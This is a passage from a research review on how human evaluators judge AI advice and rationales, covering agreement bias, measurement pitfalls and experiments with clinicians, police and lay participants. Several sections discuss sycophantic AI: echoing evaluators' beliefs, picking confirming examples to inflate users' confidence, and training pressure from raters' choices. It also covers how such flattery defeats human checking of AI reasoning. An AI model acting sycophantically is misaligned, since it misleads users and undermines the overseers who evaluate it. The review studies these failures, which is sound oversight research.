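The second experiment, with another 46 people, separated agreement from accuracy by controlling how often each advisor agreed with participants when they were right and when they were wrong. The last column of the table below follows from this design and shows how often a participant's first answer was right when the advisor agreed with it. Without advice, the figure would be 70%.

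| Virtual advisor | Agrees when participant is right | Agrees when participant is wrong | Participant right, given agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% accurate, agrees 80% of the time | 93% | 50% | 81% |
| 80% accurate, agrees 60% of the time | 79% | 17% | 92% |
| 60% accurate, agrees 80% of the time | 79% | 83% | 69% |
| 60% accurate, agrees 60% of the time | 64% | 50% | 75% |

The advisors in the middle two rows respond the same way when a participant is right. When the participant is wrong, one usually disagrees and the other usually repeats the mistake. Agreement from the advisor that repeats mistakes slightly lowers the chance that the participant was right.

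Participants without feedback nevertheless gave higher competence ratings to advisors who agreed with them more often, and their ratings did not reliably distinguish accurate advisors from inaccurate ones. Accurate advisors did influence their answers somewhat more, but agreement had the larger effect. Feedback made accuracy count for much more in the ratings, though agreement still raised both ratings and influence when accuracy was the same.

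Pescetelli and Yeung think that people also weigh agreement by their own confidence, trusting an advisor more for agreeing with answers they feel sure of. Their third experiment compared three advisors with the same accuracy and the same overall rate of agreement. One agreed more often when the participant was confident, another agreed more often when the participant was unsure, and the third's agreement did not depend on confidence. Without feedback, participants rated the first advisor highest, although its lead over the second was not statistically reliable. With feedback, participants could see their mistakes and rated the second advisor above the first, because it was more useful to them when they were in doubt.

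The participants without feedback reasoned sensibly from the assumption that the advisors' errors were independent, and they had little way of finding out that it was false, so it would be harsh to call them irrational. An evaluator checking AI answers that nobody can yet verify is in much the same position. Even a small flaw in her own reasoning may matter a good deal. In a theoretical model, Gentzkow, Wong and Zhang show that when people judge sources by comparing them with their own reasoning, small biases in that reasoning can produce large differences in whom they trust and leave them overconfident in themselves.

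The extreme case is an AI that knows what the evaluator believes and repeats it. Such an echo agrees whether she is right or wrong, so her belief should stay at 0.8. Usually she won't know whether the AI is an echo. If she thinks it equally likely that the AI is reliable, unreliable or an echo, agreement raises the probability of an echo from 33% to about 45%. The probability that the AI is reliable stays at 33%, so suspecting an echo is enough to remove her reason to trust the AI more because it agreed. Her belief in the claim itself rises only to 0.86.

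An evaluator may have good reason to be suspicious of agreement, because trusting it rewards sources for supplying it. *Media Bias and Reputation* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2006) models this in the news business. When readers can't check a story, it is reasonable for them to think a newspaper is better if it reports what they expected, so newspapers slant their stories towards readers' beliefs to gain a reputation for quality. This can leave everyone worse off, including the newspapers. The model predicts less slant when readers receive independent evidence of what happened. Training AI systems on raters' choices may create a similar pressure towards sycophancy.

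### Judging the steps

The defence is much weaker when an evaluator has to judge a rationale. Suppose half of an AI's rationales are sound, the sound ones always reach a true conclusion, and the flawed ones do so half the time. Then even when an evaluator knows for certain that a conclusion is true, the rationale for it will be flawed one time in three. Her knowledge gives her some reason to expect a sound rationale, but she still needs to read it to judge whether it is sound.

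Disbelief is more informative than agreement. If an evaluator accepts the premises and knows that the conclusion is false, at least one step must be invalid, because valid steps never lead from true premises to a false conclusion. This partly justifies selective scrutiny. An evaluator with time to check only one of two rationales will usually find more errors in the one whose conclusion she doubts. But she will miss errors she shares with the AI. In the first table, the two are wrong together 60 times in 1,000, and she has no disagreement to prompt a second look in any of those cases.

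A hospital or an AI developer that asks an evaluator to check a rationale wants to learn something from her verdict. If she approves the steps because she already believed the conclusion, her approval only reflects that belief, and anyone who treats it as independent support will count the belief twice. She can avoid this by judging the conclusion and the steps separately, for example by saying that the conclusion is probably true but the third step does not follow.

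### Telling a reasonable prior from a bias

Many experiments that seem to show biased reasoning can't distinguish it from the reasonable use of a prior. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, make this criticism of two common designs. In one, researchers describe the same methods to everyone but report different results to different people. In the other, they attribute the same information to different political parties. Both are supposed to vary only whether people want to accept the information, but they can also vary how plausible it seems or how much people trust its source.

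Mahoney used the first design well before this debate, in *Publication Prejudices* (1977). He sent 75 journal reviewers manuscripts with identical procedures but different results, and found them strongly biased against results that contradicted their own views. The reviewers may have been protecting a favourite theory, or they may have thought a surprising result was more likely to come from an error the manuscript didn't mention. In *Evaluating Scientific Research in the Context of Prior Belief*, Masnick and Zimmerman had 94 people predict a study's outcome before reading about it. People rated the methods more highly when the study confirmed their prediction, and either explanation could apply here too.

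Tappin and colleagues show only that, given the studies' designs, priors could have caused these results. Even so, *Evidence can change partisan minds but less so in hostile contexts* (2025) cites their work in concluding that earlier research does not justify claims of pervasive partisan motivated reasoning. Researchers can avoid the problem by giving people a belief they have no reason to care about. For *The Theory-Ladenness of Data*, researchers gave some participants evidence that dinosaurs were cold-blooded and others evidence that they were warm-blooded, and both groups came to believe strongly in the theory they had been given. Few people have a stake in which theory is true, so a difference in how the groups judged later data would be hard to attribute to motive.

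A judgment can be unreasonable even without a motive, since a person who doesn't care about the answer can still count a belief twice. A better test compares how far people's beliefs move with how far their priors justify moving. Before the AI answers, the evaluator states how probable the claim is and how likely the AI is to agree. After the answer, she states her belief again. Under Bayes' rule, her possible later beliefs, weighted by how likely she thought each one was, must average out to her original belief. In the worked example, she gives the AI a 0.62 chance of agreeing, which would raise her belief to 0.90, and a 0.38 chance of disagreeing, which would lower it to 0.63. The weighted average is about 0.80, where she began. If she counts her belief twice, the average is about 0.83, which means that even before seeing the answer, she can expect it to make her more confident.

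Dorst points out in *Rational Polarization* that, on standard Bayesian assumptions, people can't reasonably expect new evidence to shift their opinions in a particular direction, whatever their background beliefs. Alice may become surer that the death penalty works after reading two conflicting studies, but she can't reasonably expect beforehand that whatever studies she reads will make her surer. Dorst thinks predictable shifts in opinion can sometimes be rational, and rejects those assumptions for that reason. It is hard to see what would justify such a shift in an evaluator who has only seen whether an AI agrees with her.

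An evaluator who wrongly assumes that the AI's errors are independent of her own would pass this test, because her beliefs are consistent with each other. Researchers would also need to test her on questions with known answers, including some where the AI makes the same mistakes she does, to see whether she is right nine times in ten when she says she is 90% sure.

The test can be simpler when evaluators judge the steps. Researchers could truthfully tell them that flawed rationales are equally common for conclusions they believe and conclusions they doubt. Belief in a conclusion would then be no evidence that the steps leading to it are sound, so an evaluator who still accepted more of the flawed rationales for conclusions she believed could not justify this by what she knew. The instruction should have some effect, since Dube and colleagues found that people adjust when told how many arguments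 in a set are valid.

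## Do people follow AI advice more when it matches their own judgment?

People nearly always give the AI's answer when it matches the one they already had, but this doesn't show that the match influenced them. Suppose a doctor diagnoses flu, an AI then recommends the same diagnosis, and she records flu. A researcher can count this as accepting the AI's recommendation even if the doctor ignored it.

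### The measurement trap

The table below shows three invented evaluators. For each of 100 cases, they record an answer, see the AI's answer and then answer again. The AI's answer matches their first answer in 60 cases and contradicts it in 40.

| Invented evaluator | Gives AI's answer when it agrees | Gives AI's answer when it contradicts | Gap | Answers the AI changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the AI | 100% | 0% | 100 points | 0 |
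| Switches in half of contradictions | 100% | 50% | 50 points | 20 |
| Always defers to the AI | 100% | 100% | 0 points | 40 |

If people tend to stick to their first answers, their final answers will match AI advice more often when the advice agrees with those first answers. This difference is often cited as evidence that people favour AI advice that agrees with them, but it may only show that they rarely change their minds. It is largest for an evaluator who ignores the AI. Counting changed answers can mislead in the opposite direction, by making people seem to favour advice that contradicts them. People have little reason to change an answer the AI has just repeated, so almost all changes will follow contradictions, whatever people think of the AI.

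Some outcomes avoid this trap. An evaluator who ignores the AI won't grow more confident when it agrees or take longer to answer when it disagrees. Ratings of how far people trust the advice don't depend automatically on their first answer either. Researchers can also look at errors that the person and the AI share, and ask whether the AI's agreement stops people from correcting their own mistakes. For this they need to know how many mistakes people would have corrected without any advice:

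effect of false confirmation = (share of wrong first answers kept after the AI repeats them) − (share kept after a second look without advice)

If people keep 98% of their wrong answers when the AI gives the same ones, but would have kept 90% anyway, the AI's agreement raises the rate by only 8 percentage points.

An outcome that avoids the trap still doesn't prove bias, since agreement from a reasonably accurate source should make people more confident.

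### Police officers, psychologists and civil servants

In *Just like I thought*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) gave 124 Dutch police officers advice from a mock AI system on how to fence off the area around a crime. The officers worked through three short scenarios, which gave 294 observations. The advice either matched their intuitive professional judgment or did not, and it came with or without an explanation. Officers trusted and followed the advice more when it matched their judgment. Explanations made no difference to their trust.

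The researchers concluded that officers are prone to confirmation bias and not to automation bias. The finding about following recommendations can't establish this, because officers who ignored the system would have produced the same result. The researchers also say that AI systems do not overturn officers' intuitive judgments, which makes the officers sound rather like the first evaluator in the table. This casts doubt on the hope that AI will correct officers' biases, but it doesn't mean that a matching recommendation made the officers more confident.

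The trust ratings are better evidence, though an officer may rate a recommendation highly simply because she thinks it is right. The result for explanations is more informative because it suggests that giving reasons did little to persuade officers. Wysocki and colleagues found something similar among people deciding whether to admit cancer patients with COVID-19 to hospital. According to Rosbach and colleagues, participants used the AI's explanations to justify their first decisions but kept those decisions when the explanations contradicted them. Neither result shows whether people can tell good reasons from bad ones.

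Bashkirova and Krpan (2024), in *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, found much the same in the mental-health experiment mentioned earlier. Participants trusted the mock AI's advice more, and accepted it more readily, when it matched their initial diagnosis. Their willingness to accept it doesn't show that the advice influenced them, since someone who has just diagnosed depression will naturally say she is likely to accept a recommendation of depression.

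Participants who claimed more expertise were more sceptical when the AI contradicted them. They may have been overconfident, but if they really were more expert, they had better reason to trust their own diagnosis. The experiment can't separate these explanations because it relied on self-reported expertise.

Some studies check whether advice matches a stereotype instead of recording participants' own judgments. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands in which people received predictions from either an algorithm or a human expert. In the second experiment, with 904 participants, people were more likely to follow the prediction when it fitted a stereotype about a social group. Whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert made no significant difference, so the effect was not specific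 to AI.

The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, did not replicate the effect of stereotypes. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that civil servants had become more alert to discrimination after a recent scandal, in which Dutch authorities used an algorithm to help detect childcare benefits fraud, with discriminatory results. This is plausible, but they proposed it after the fact, and the earlier positive result may instead have been a fluke. The effect is also hard to measure, because people who hold a stereotype might have made the same decision without any prediction.

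### Changes in confidence

In *What's the Difference?*, 81 participants read short descriptions of patients, chose one of three diagnoses and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. They then heard a spoken recommendation and chose again. The researchers had written a recommendation for every possible diagnosis, so the software could select one that matched or contradicted the participant's first choice. Each participant heard four matching and four contradicting recommendations. The voice was human-like for half of the cases and machine-like for the other half, which made no detectable difference.

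When the AI confirmed people's initial diagnosis, their final diagnosis matched the AI's 98.8% of the time. When it contradicted them, they switched to its diagnosis 45.7% of the time. Nearly all of the AI's influence on diagnoses came from these contradictions, even though the gap in acceptance looks like a strong preference for agreement. The researchers accept that automation bias alone could explain these figures.

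The researchers rely more on confidence, which rose by 0.96 points after confirmation and fell by only 0.09 after contradiction. In their view, confidence would have fallen about as much as it rose if people were equally sensitive to both kinds of evidence.

However, people who switch diagnoses report their confidence in the new one, so their confidence can reasonably go up. Suppose the AI is right 70% of the time and, when wrong, is equally likely to name either of the two wrong diagnoses. The table shows how Bayes' rule would change the confidence of two unbiased people who each start out thinking that the two diagnoses they didn't choose are equally likely.

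| Confidence in first choice | After AI agrees | After AI contradicts |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 82% | 61%, in the AI's diagnosis |
| 80% | 95% | 59%, still in the first choice |

Averaged over these two people, confidence rises by about 24 percentage points when the AI's diagnosis matches their own and falls by about 5 when it differs. Neither person favours evidence for what they already believe. The fall is smaller because the less certain person adopts the AI's diagnosis and becomes more confident in it than she was in her own.

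The real participants behaved somewhat like this. Those who switched diagnosis became slightly more confident (by 0.24 points), while those who kept theirs became less confident (by 0.36). The drop is better evidence of bias than the rise, because it is much smaller than the gain after confirmation. But the people who kept their diagnosis probably included those who trusted the AI least, who had less reason to lose confidence when it contradicted them.

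An earlier experiment by Kappes and colleagues (2020), also described in *What's the Difference?*, is harder to explain this way. Participants bet on their own judgment and could adjust the bet after seeing a partner's judgment. Agreement raised their confidence more than disagreement lowered it, and they considered how strong the partner's opinion was only when the partner agreed. An unbiased person should consider its strength in either case. However, the advice did not come from an AI. Vodrahalli and colleagues (2022) found that AI advice increased people's certainty more when it agreed with their initial judgment, but we would expect that from reasonable people too.

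Participants in the diagnosis experiment took an average of 6.0 seconds to answer when the AI contradicted their judgment, compared with 2.7 seconds when it agreed. This resembles the selective scrutiny that psychologists have found with other kinds of evidence. But timing started only after the recommendation had finished playing, and participants had no text of it to check on screen. They probably spent some of the extra time deciding whether to change their answer. The experiment also didn't score diagnoses as correct or incorrect, so it can't show whether the extra time was useful, or how often the AI's agreement kept people from correcting a mistake.

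### False confirmation

Rosenbacke studied medical professionals who used an AI to assess the risk of recurring ear infections. According to Rosbach and colleagues' summary, almost none of them revised a wrong decision after the AI had confirmed it, and these cases made up two thirds of all the errors in the study. Shared errors can therefore be a serious problem, but this result doesn't show how many of them the AI caused, because medical professionals may rarely revise a decision on a second look even without an AI's agreement.

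Rosbach and colleagues looked for the same effect in the pathologist study described earlier, by comparing estimates of tumour cells made with and without AI help. They used a real AI system, which counted cells accurately in about half of the images and made sizeable errors in others.

The first analysis covered cases where the expert's first estimate, the AI's estimate and the final estimate were all too high or all too low, and the final estimate was off by more than five percentage points. For each additional percentage point between the expert's first estimate and the AI's, the final estimate was about 0.61 points further from the AI's.

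This result is another case of the measurement trap, since it would appear even if experts did not follow an AI more closely when it was near their own view. Suppose a pathologist always moves 39% of the way from her own estimate towards the AI's. If her estimate is 40% and the AI's is 50%, she ends up at about 44%, which is 6 points from the AI's. If the AI's estimate is 70%, she ends up at about 52%, which is 18 points from it. In both cases the remaining gap is about 61% of the original gap, which produces the coefficient of 0.61.

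Rosbach and colleagues saw this problem and ran a second analysis of how much weight experts gave to each figure. The table shows the results for cases where the AI was within 15 points of the expert's first estimate and cases where it was further away.

| | AI within 15 points | AI further away |
|---|---|---|
| Number of cases | 78 | 139 |
| Weight on expert's first estimate | 0.25 | 0.47 |
| Weight on AI's estimate | 0.60 | 0.43 |
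| Average confidence (1 to 5) | 3.87 | 3.24 |
| Average share of the way moved towards AI | 0.55 | 0.49 |

This is the most direct evidence that experts give more weight to an AI that shares their mistake, but it has some weaknesses. When two figures are close together, it is hard to tell which influenced the final estimate, so the weights in the first column are probably imprecise. Also, for the close advice but not the distant advice, the researchers kept only cases in which the final estimate was wrong in the same direction as the AI's. This may have made the AI look more influential.

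Experts may feel surer about some images than others whatever the AI does, which could also explain the confidence ratings. The comparison doesn't subtract how confident they were without the AI.

The last row comes from a measure that divides the size of the change in the expert's estimate by the sum of that change and the remaining distance to the AI's figure. When the expert's first estimate is close to the AI's figure, random variation can be counted as influence. An expert who first says 40%, sees the AI's figure of 42% and then says 38% has moved away from the AI but still gets a score of 0.33.

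Rosbach and colleagues expected time pressure to make confirmation bias worse. For half of the images, they gave experts a ten-second countdown and blurred the image after three quarters of that time. The coefficient from the first analysis was lower with the countdown (0.56) than without it (0.65), and the researchers concluded that time pressure reduced confirmation bias.

A simpler explanation may be that time pressure lowered the coefficient just by making experts rely more on the AI, whether or not it agreed with them. The invented pathologist's coefficient is 0.61 because she moves 39% of the way toward the AI's advice, and it would fall to 0.56 if she moved 44%. The experts did move further under time pressure, an average of 55% of the way, compared with 49% without it. Rosbach and colleagues suggest that automation bias may take over when time is short. Rastogi and colleagues (2022)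 also found that participants disagreed with incorrect AI predictions more often when they had 25 seconds instead of 10.

### Moving towards unwelcome advice

If people mainly follow advice that matches their own judgment, they should discount advice that is far from it. Pálfi, Arora and Kostopoulou (2022), in *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement*, tested this with British general practitioners. The doctors estimated the probability that hypothetical patients had colorectal cancer, and could revise their estimates after seeing one from QCancer, a validated risk calculator.

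The researchers measured the weight of advice, which is the share of the distance to the advice that a person moves:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

A doctor who first estimates a 10% risk, sees advice of 4% and settles on 7% has moved halfway towards the advice, giving it a weight of 0.5. This measure is undefined when the advice matches the first estimate, so it doesn't count agreement as following advice. In most earlier experiments, people gave advice less weight than their own estimate. In the first experiment to report such a measure, participants estimated how many cattle were infected in an outbreak, and mostly gave advice a weight between 0.2 and 0.3.

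The doctors gave the algorithm and their own judgment about equal weight on average, and the algorithm's influence did not fall substantially when the two conflicted. They were volunteers who had taken part in the group's previous research, so they may have been more open to algorithms than most doctors. Still, their behaviour contrasts with an earlier study of 15 general practitioners, in which the experienced ones claimed to ignore the algorithm when it contradicted them.

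Even if doctors had given distant advice less weight, that wouldn't have shown that they rejected it for being unwelcome. A doctor who starts at 10% might move 4 points towards advice of 20% and 10 points towards advice of 50%. The weight, which is the share of the gap she closes, falls from 0.40 to 0.25, although the distant advice moved her estimate further. Pálfi and colleagues explain that a better sign of rejection is a doctor moving fewer points towards very distant advice than towards moderately distant advice.

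Rosbach and colleagues' results conflict with this less than they appear to. When the AI's estimate was more than 15 points from the pathologists' first estimate, they still gave it almost as much weight as their own. Other clinicians also seem willing to take advice from algorithms. *An online randomised controlled trial of prognosticating imminent death* found that palliative-care professionals gave advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than another clinician.

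People have also moved towards unwelcome advice from a chatbot. In *Annie, Are You Okay?*, Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026) asked 240 Americans with investing experience to rank three anonymised pharmaceutical stocks. The participants then discussed their ranking with a conversational AI, which argued for a ranking the researchers had assigned it in advance. When the participants ranked the stocks again, 47% changed their ranking.

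People who had disagreed most with the AI moved furthest towards its ranking. This is partly inevitable, since someone who already agrees can't move any closer, so the researchers also calculated what share of the available distance each person covered. That share was 50% for people who had partly disagreed with the AI and 45% for those who had disagreed as much as possible. The data favoured no difference between the two groups by about 5 to 1.

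Yet people who had disagreed more also rated the AI's advice as less correct. Judging by these ratings alone, Rahman and colleagues' participants seemed to favour advice that matched their own judgment, but their choices show little sign of this. Trust ratings, like those from the police officers, may therefore be a poor guide to how much advice changes what people do.

The task made it fairly easy for participants to change their minds. The researchers had chosen stocks that were about equally good investments, so no ranking was correct, and participants had to send at least five messages before they could rank the stocks again. People may be less likely to change their first answer when they have good reasons for it. Participants who described themselves as advanced or expert investors changed their rankings less often than the others (39% compared with 52%), but this difference was no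 longer significant after correcting for the number of tests.

### Using agreement to judge an AI

Agreement can also affect how much people rely on an AI in later cases. *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited* (Lu and Yin, 2021) found that when people had no information about a model's performance, their reliance on it depended on how often it agreed with them in cases where they felt confident. The effect changed once they learned how accurate the model was overall.

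The measurement trap alone doesn't explain this, since people who simply stuck to their own answers would not rely more on a model because it had agreed with them. As with Pescetelli and Yeung's virtual advisors, this extra reliance makes sense only if people's confident answers are usually right and the model doesn't repeat their mistakes.

People also respond to agreement within an AI system. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to judge used car prices with help from a system that combined an assessment of the photographs with an assessment of the technical specifications. Some participants saw only the combined advice, while others also saw the two assessments. The researchers chose the cars so that the combined advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the two assessments agreed.

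Participants followed the advice more when they could see that the assessments agreed, whether or not the advice was correct. The researchers compared people who saw the assessments with people who didn't. Both groups were equally likely to agree with the AI beforehand, so prior agreement doesn't explain the difference.

The participants had no obvious way of knowing that agreement was uninformative, and two assessments based on different evidence often deserve more trust when they agree. By the same reasoning, disagreement should have made participants doubt the advice, but seeing the assessments disagree did not change their decisions. Mishra and colleagues had predicted that disagreement would have the larger effect.

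## Does a welcome conclusion hide flaws in AI reasoning, and does an unwelcome one expose them?

Nobody seems to have run a full two-by-two experiment on AI-written reasoning that crosses the soundness of a rationale with beliefs evaluators stated beforehand. A few studies come close, and others cover one part of the question.

Much of the research on AI explanations varies only whether the AI's answer is right. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), participants judged AI answers after seeing different kinds of explanation. Those who saw the model's reasoning trace (the text a model writes while working towards an answer) judged 64.5% of the answers correct, but 41.9% of the answers they accepted were wrong. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports a more encouraging result on questions from the LSAT, the American law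 school admission test. People who saw a language model's explanations answered 72.5% correctly, compared with 48.5% for people who saw only its answers. They also recovered from 47.5% of the model's mistakes, more than people given any other kind of help.

Showing people an AI's reasons can therefore lead them to accept its mistakes or help them catch some, but these figures don't separate people who already believed the AI's answer from people who doubted it.

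### Moral verdicts that match or clash with the consensus

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, came closest to filling all four cells of the two-by-two table. They showed each of 800 Americans one picture with a short description of a social situation, an AI's step-by-step reasoning about it, and the AI's verdict on whether the behaviour was morally wrong. The researchers left some of the reasoning unaltered. In the rest, they removed a necessary step, made one step contradict another, or added a detail that was in neither the picture nor the description. People had already labelled the behaviour in each situation acceptable or unacceptable, and the AI's verdict either matched that label or reversed it.

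Participants first said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error. The table shows how many reported none.

| Reasoning | Verdict matches the label | Verdict reverses the label |
|---|---|---|
| No planted error | 96% | 73% |
| Missing step | 69% | 52% |
| Contradiction | 45% | 18% |
| Invented detail | 49% | 22% |

Averaged over the three kinds of error, 54% of participants missed the flaw when the verdict matched the label, and 31% missed it when the verdict reversed it. If the label roughly reflects what participants believed, agreeing with the verdict raised acceptance of flawed rationales by about 24 percentage points. But it raised acceptance of clean rationales by almost as much (23 points). People who saw a verdict they probably disliked reported more errors of every kind, including ones the researchers hadn't planted.

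The pattern looks more like the lowered bar that Dube and colleagues found with syllogisms than like worse detection of flaws. By the same formulas, the bar for accepting a rationale (the criterion) was −0.93 when the verdict matched the label and −0.05 when it did not. Sensitivity was about 1.6 for matching verdicts and 1.1 for the others, so if anything people were better at telling flawed reasoning from clean reasoning when they probably agreed with the verdict. That difference is uncertain because it depends heavily on the 4% of people who reported an error in clean reasoning for a matching verdict, or about four people if the groups were equal in size. If ten people had done so, sensitivity for matching verdicts would have been about 1.2.

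Park and colleagues didn't ask participants what they thought before showing them the AI's reasoning, which is the study's main weakness. On average, the labels were a reasonable substitute for prior beliefs, since people who saw clean reasoning rated their agreement with the verdict at 5.86 out of 7 when it matched the label and 2.54 when it didn't. But some participants must have disagreed with the labels, which probably makes the effect of belief look smaller than it was. Participants' agreement ratings can't replace a measure of prior belief, because they gave those ratings after looking for errors.

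The supposedly clean reasoning may also have been flawed when it led to the opposite verdict. If the label was right, that reasoning must have contained an error, perhaps in a moral premise that the researchers' checks weren't designed to catch. Some of the 27% who reported an error in it may have been right.

A matching verdict raised the share of people who overlooked a missing step by 17 points, compared with 27 points for contradictions and invented details. One might have expected a larger effect for missing steps, because a reader who accepts the verdict can fill in the step without noticing. Missing steps are still a serious problem, because they were the hardest errors to notice whatever the verdict and the most common flaw when Park and colleagues examined reasoning that six AI models had produced without tampering.

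### What the experiment shows about scrutiny

*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) states that agreement with an AI's judgment can reduce scrutiny of its reasoning. The only work it cites for this claim is *Critical or Compliant?*, an earlier paper by some of the same researchers. The earlier paper is more cautious in one place, where it says that its findings "do not show that agreement causes less attention", but elsewhere it says that people who agree with the model are less likely to examine its reasoning.

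Participants who agreed more with the verdict reported fewer errors (a correlation of −0.29), but this doesn't show that agreement made them miss errors, because noticing an error is also a reason to disagree. Comparing people who were shown different verdicts avoids this problem, because the researchers decided which verdict each person saw. But that comparison measures how many errors people reported, not how closely they read. Someone might read every step carefully, feel uneasy about one of them, and not report it because the verdict seems right.

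*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* doesn't settle this question, because its experiment neither varied how sound the advice was nor measured how closely participants scrutinized it. The researchers gave 121 people a questionnaire about their values and then showed them eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to go to a close friend's birthday party or stay home to prepare a work presentation. Three AI advisors replied to each dilemma. For someone who valued caring for others above achievement, one advisor recommended the party because going would show care, another recommended it because going would strengthen their reputation, and the third recommended staying home to avoid overextending themselves and straining the friendship.

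Participants most often wanted to ask the advisor that shared their values but recommended against the decision those values favoured (40% of choices). The advisor that matched both their values and the favoured decision got 31%, and the one that matched only the decision got 29%. This suggests that people don't just look for an AI that agrees with them. However, two of the three advisors always recommended the favoured decision, so people who wanted that recommendation had to split their choices between them. Together those two advisors got 60% of the choices, slightly less than the 67% expected if people had chosen at random. The researchers also inferred the favoured decision from the questionnaire, and some participants may have preferred the opposite.

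### When the reasons themselves seem right

Evaluators can have prior beliefs about the reasons an AI gives as well as about its conclusion. In *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022) argue that people can't use an explanation to find a model's mistakes unless they bring some knowledge of their own. They mean explanations of how the model reached its answer, such as highlighting the words that influenced it most. Such an explanation contains no information about the right answer beyond what the model has already used. In their example, an alien who knows no human language sorts articles by topic with a model's help. If the model highlights "basketball", the alien can learn that the model connects this string of characters with sport, but can't tell whether the connection is good.

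A language model can cite facts in its explanation for the reader to look up. But readers rarely look up everything, and they often judge a premise by whether it sounds right.

To test the role of intuition, Chen and colleagues wrote the supposed model's output themselves so that they could control how well its explanations fitted what people already thought. Participants agreed with the model's predictions more often when the explanation fitted their intuitions. Another group, who saw an anonymised version of the task so that they couldn't use their intuitions, agreed with the model more often than people who saw the normal version.

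The second result bears on whether people are lenient when they agree or strict when they disagree. If people with no intuitions accept a lot, intuition must often give people grounds for rejection. This comparison is only weak evidence, though, because the people who could use their intuitions saw some explanations that fitted those intuitions and some that did not. The experiment measured agreement with predictions, so it does not show how well people would notice a bad explanation that fitted their intuitions.

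Intuition can also lead people to reject good reasons. Chen and colleagues discuss a model that detects fake hotel reviews and treats the word "Chicago" as an important clue. The word is useful because paid writers had produced the collection's fake reviews by inventing stays at Chicago hotels, and people who make up a story tend to leave out specific details such as place names. Most people would mistakenly dismiss the explanation as absurd and trust the model less.

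People may accept wrong answers more often than right ones when the wrong answers are more plausible. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment with questions that fewer than half of people had answered correctly in a pilot study. Participants who saw a language model's answer without an explanation or sources agreed with 78.2% of wrong answers and 67.2% of right ones. They also spent less time on the wrong answers (0.89 minutes compared with 1.05). The researchers warn that this probably reflects the questions they chose and is not a general finding. The result is also consistent with the model's mistakes resembling the participants' own, but confirming that would require knowing what each participant thought before seeing the answer.

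### An unfinished test with false headlines

In the experiment with the "Abort-a-Palooza" headline, Danry and colleagues recorded people's beliefs before showing them the AI's verdict, and knew which of the AI's explanations were logically valid. They therefore have data on valid and invalid reasoning for conclusions that people believed or doubted.

When the AI called a false headline true without explaining why, people's belief in it rose by about 0.71 points on the five-point scale, and an explanation added another 0.32 points. For false headlines, logically invalid explanations were less convincing than valid ones, so people noticed some of the difference in the quality of the reasoning.

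The researchers also examined whether people were easier or harder to persuade depending on their score on a test of reflective thinking, their trust in AI, and how much they thought they knew about the topic. People who claimed to know more were somewhat more persuaded by deceptive explanations of false headlines. But knowing about a topic is different from believing a particular headline, and the researchers report no test of whether people's first rating of a headline changed the effect of an invalid explanation.

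The data are public, so someone else could run this test, but it would need care. A person who first rates a headline at 5 can't go any higher, so belief would seem to make people harder to persuade even if they accepted every step of the explanation. Comparing people who gave the same first rating would help. The valid and invalid explanations were also often about different headlines, some of which may simply have been easier to believe. Finally, people rated the headlines rather than the explanations.

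### Misleading someone with true examples

An AI can also strengthen a false belief without giving a reason that a careful reader could fault. Batista and Griffiths (2026) studied this in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, using a version of the 2-4-6 task whose hidden rule was that all three numbers must be even.

Suppose a user gives a 50% probability to that rule and 50% to a narrower one, that the numbers go up in twos from an even number. She tells the AI that she suspects the narrower rule, and it shows her 8-10-12. She thinks the AI picks at random from the sequences the true rule allows. Every sequence goes up in twos under the narrower rule, but perhaps only one in twenty does under the broader one. By Bayes' rule, her belief in the narrower rule should rise to about 95%, and a second such example should take it above 99%.

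But the AI chose 8-10-12 because of what she had told it. An AI that always picks examples to fit the user's guess *h*\* draws them from p(*d* | *h*\*), the probability of each example if the guess is right, when it should draw them from the process that really produces the numbers. Batista and Griffiths prove that if users choose their guesses in proportion to how probable they think each rule is, such examples do not change the average belief in any rule. Here, half the users would still favour the narrower rule and half the broader one, but each user would tend to grow surer of her own guess. This can happen even if the users are unbiased and reason correctly, because they falsely assume that the AI is not tailoring its examples.

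In the experiment, 557 people each talked to GPT-5.1, an OpenAI language model. They saw three sequences, beginning with 2-4-6, and after each one they guessed the rule and rated their confidence. The table shows how many had found the rule by the end.

| How the AI chose its sequences | Found the rule |
|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% |
| To contradict the person's guess | 14.1% |
| Freely, with instructions to praise the person's thinking | 11.8% |
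| To confirm the person's guess | 8.4% |
| Freely, with no special instructions | 5.9% |

The ordinary chatbot did no better than the one instructed to confirm people's guesses, and Batista and Griffiths report that it inflated confidence about as much as sycophantic instructions did. The confidence comparisons are less reliable than the discovery comparisons, because 16.1% of the people who saw random numbers left without giving a final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% of those whose guesses the AI confirmed.

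Random examples helped people find the rule much more than contradiction did. People whose guesses the AI contradicted found the rule slightly more often than people whose guesses it confirmed, but the difference was not statistically significant. A sequence such as 2-8-14 rules out "increases by two", but the person may then try "increases by six" or some other narrow rule. A random sequence that goes up and down rules out many narrow rules at once. So whether somebody chose the evidence with the person's belief in mind may matter more than whether the evidence is unwelcome.

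This experiment doesn't fit the two-by-two table, because the AI's sequences all obeyed the true rule and contained no false premise or invalid step. Even an evaluator who checked 8-10-12 strictly would find nothing wrong with it. To find the flaw, she would have to ask how the AI had chosen that sequence.

### Rejecting an argument without finding its flaw

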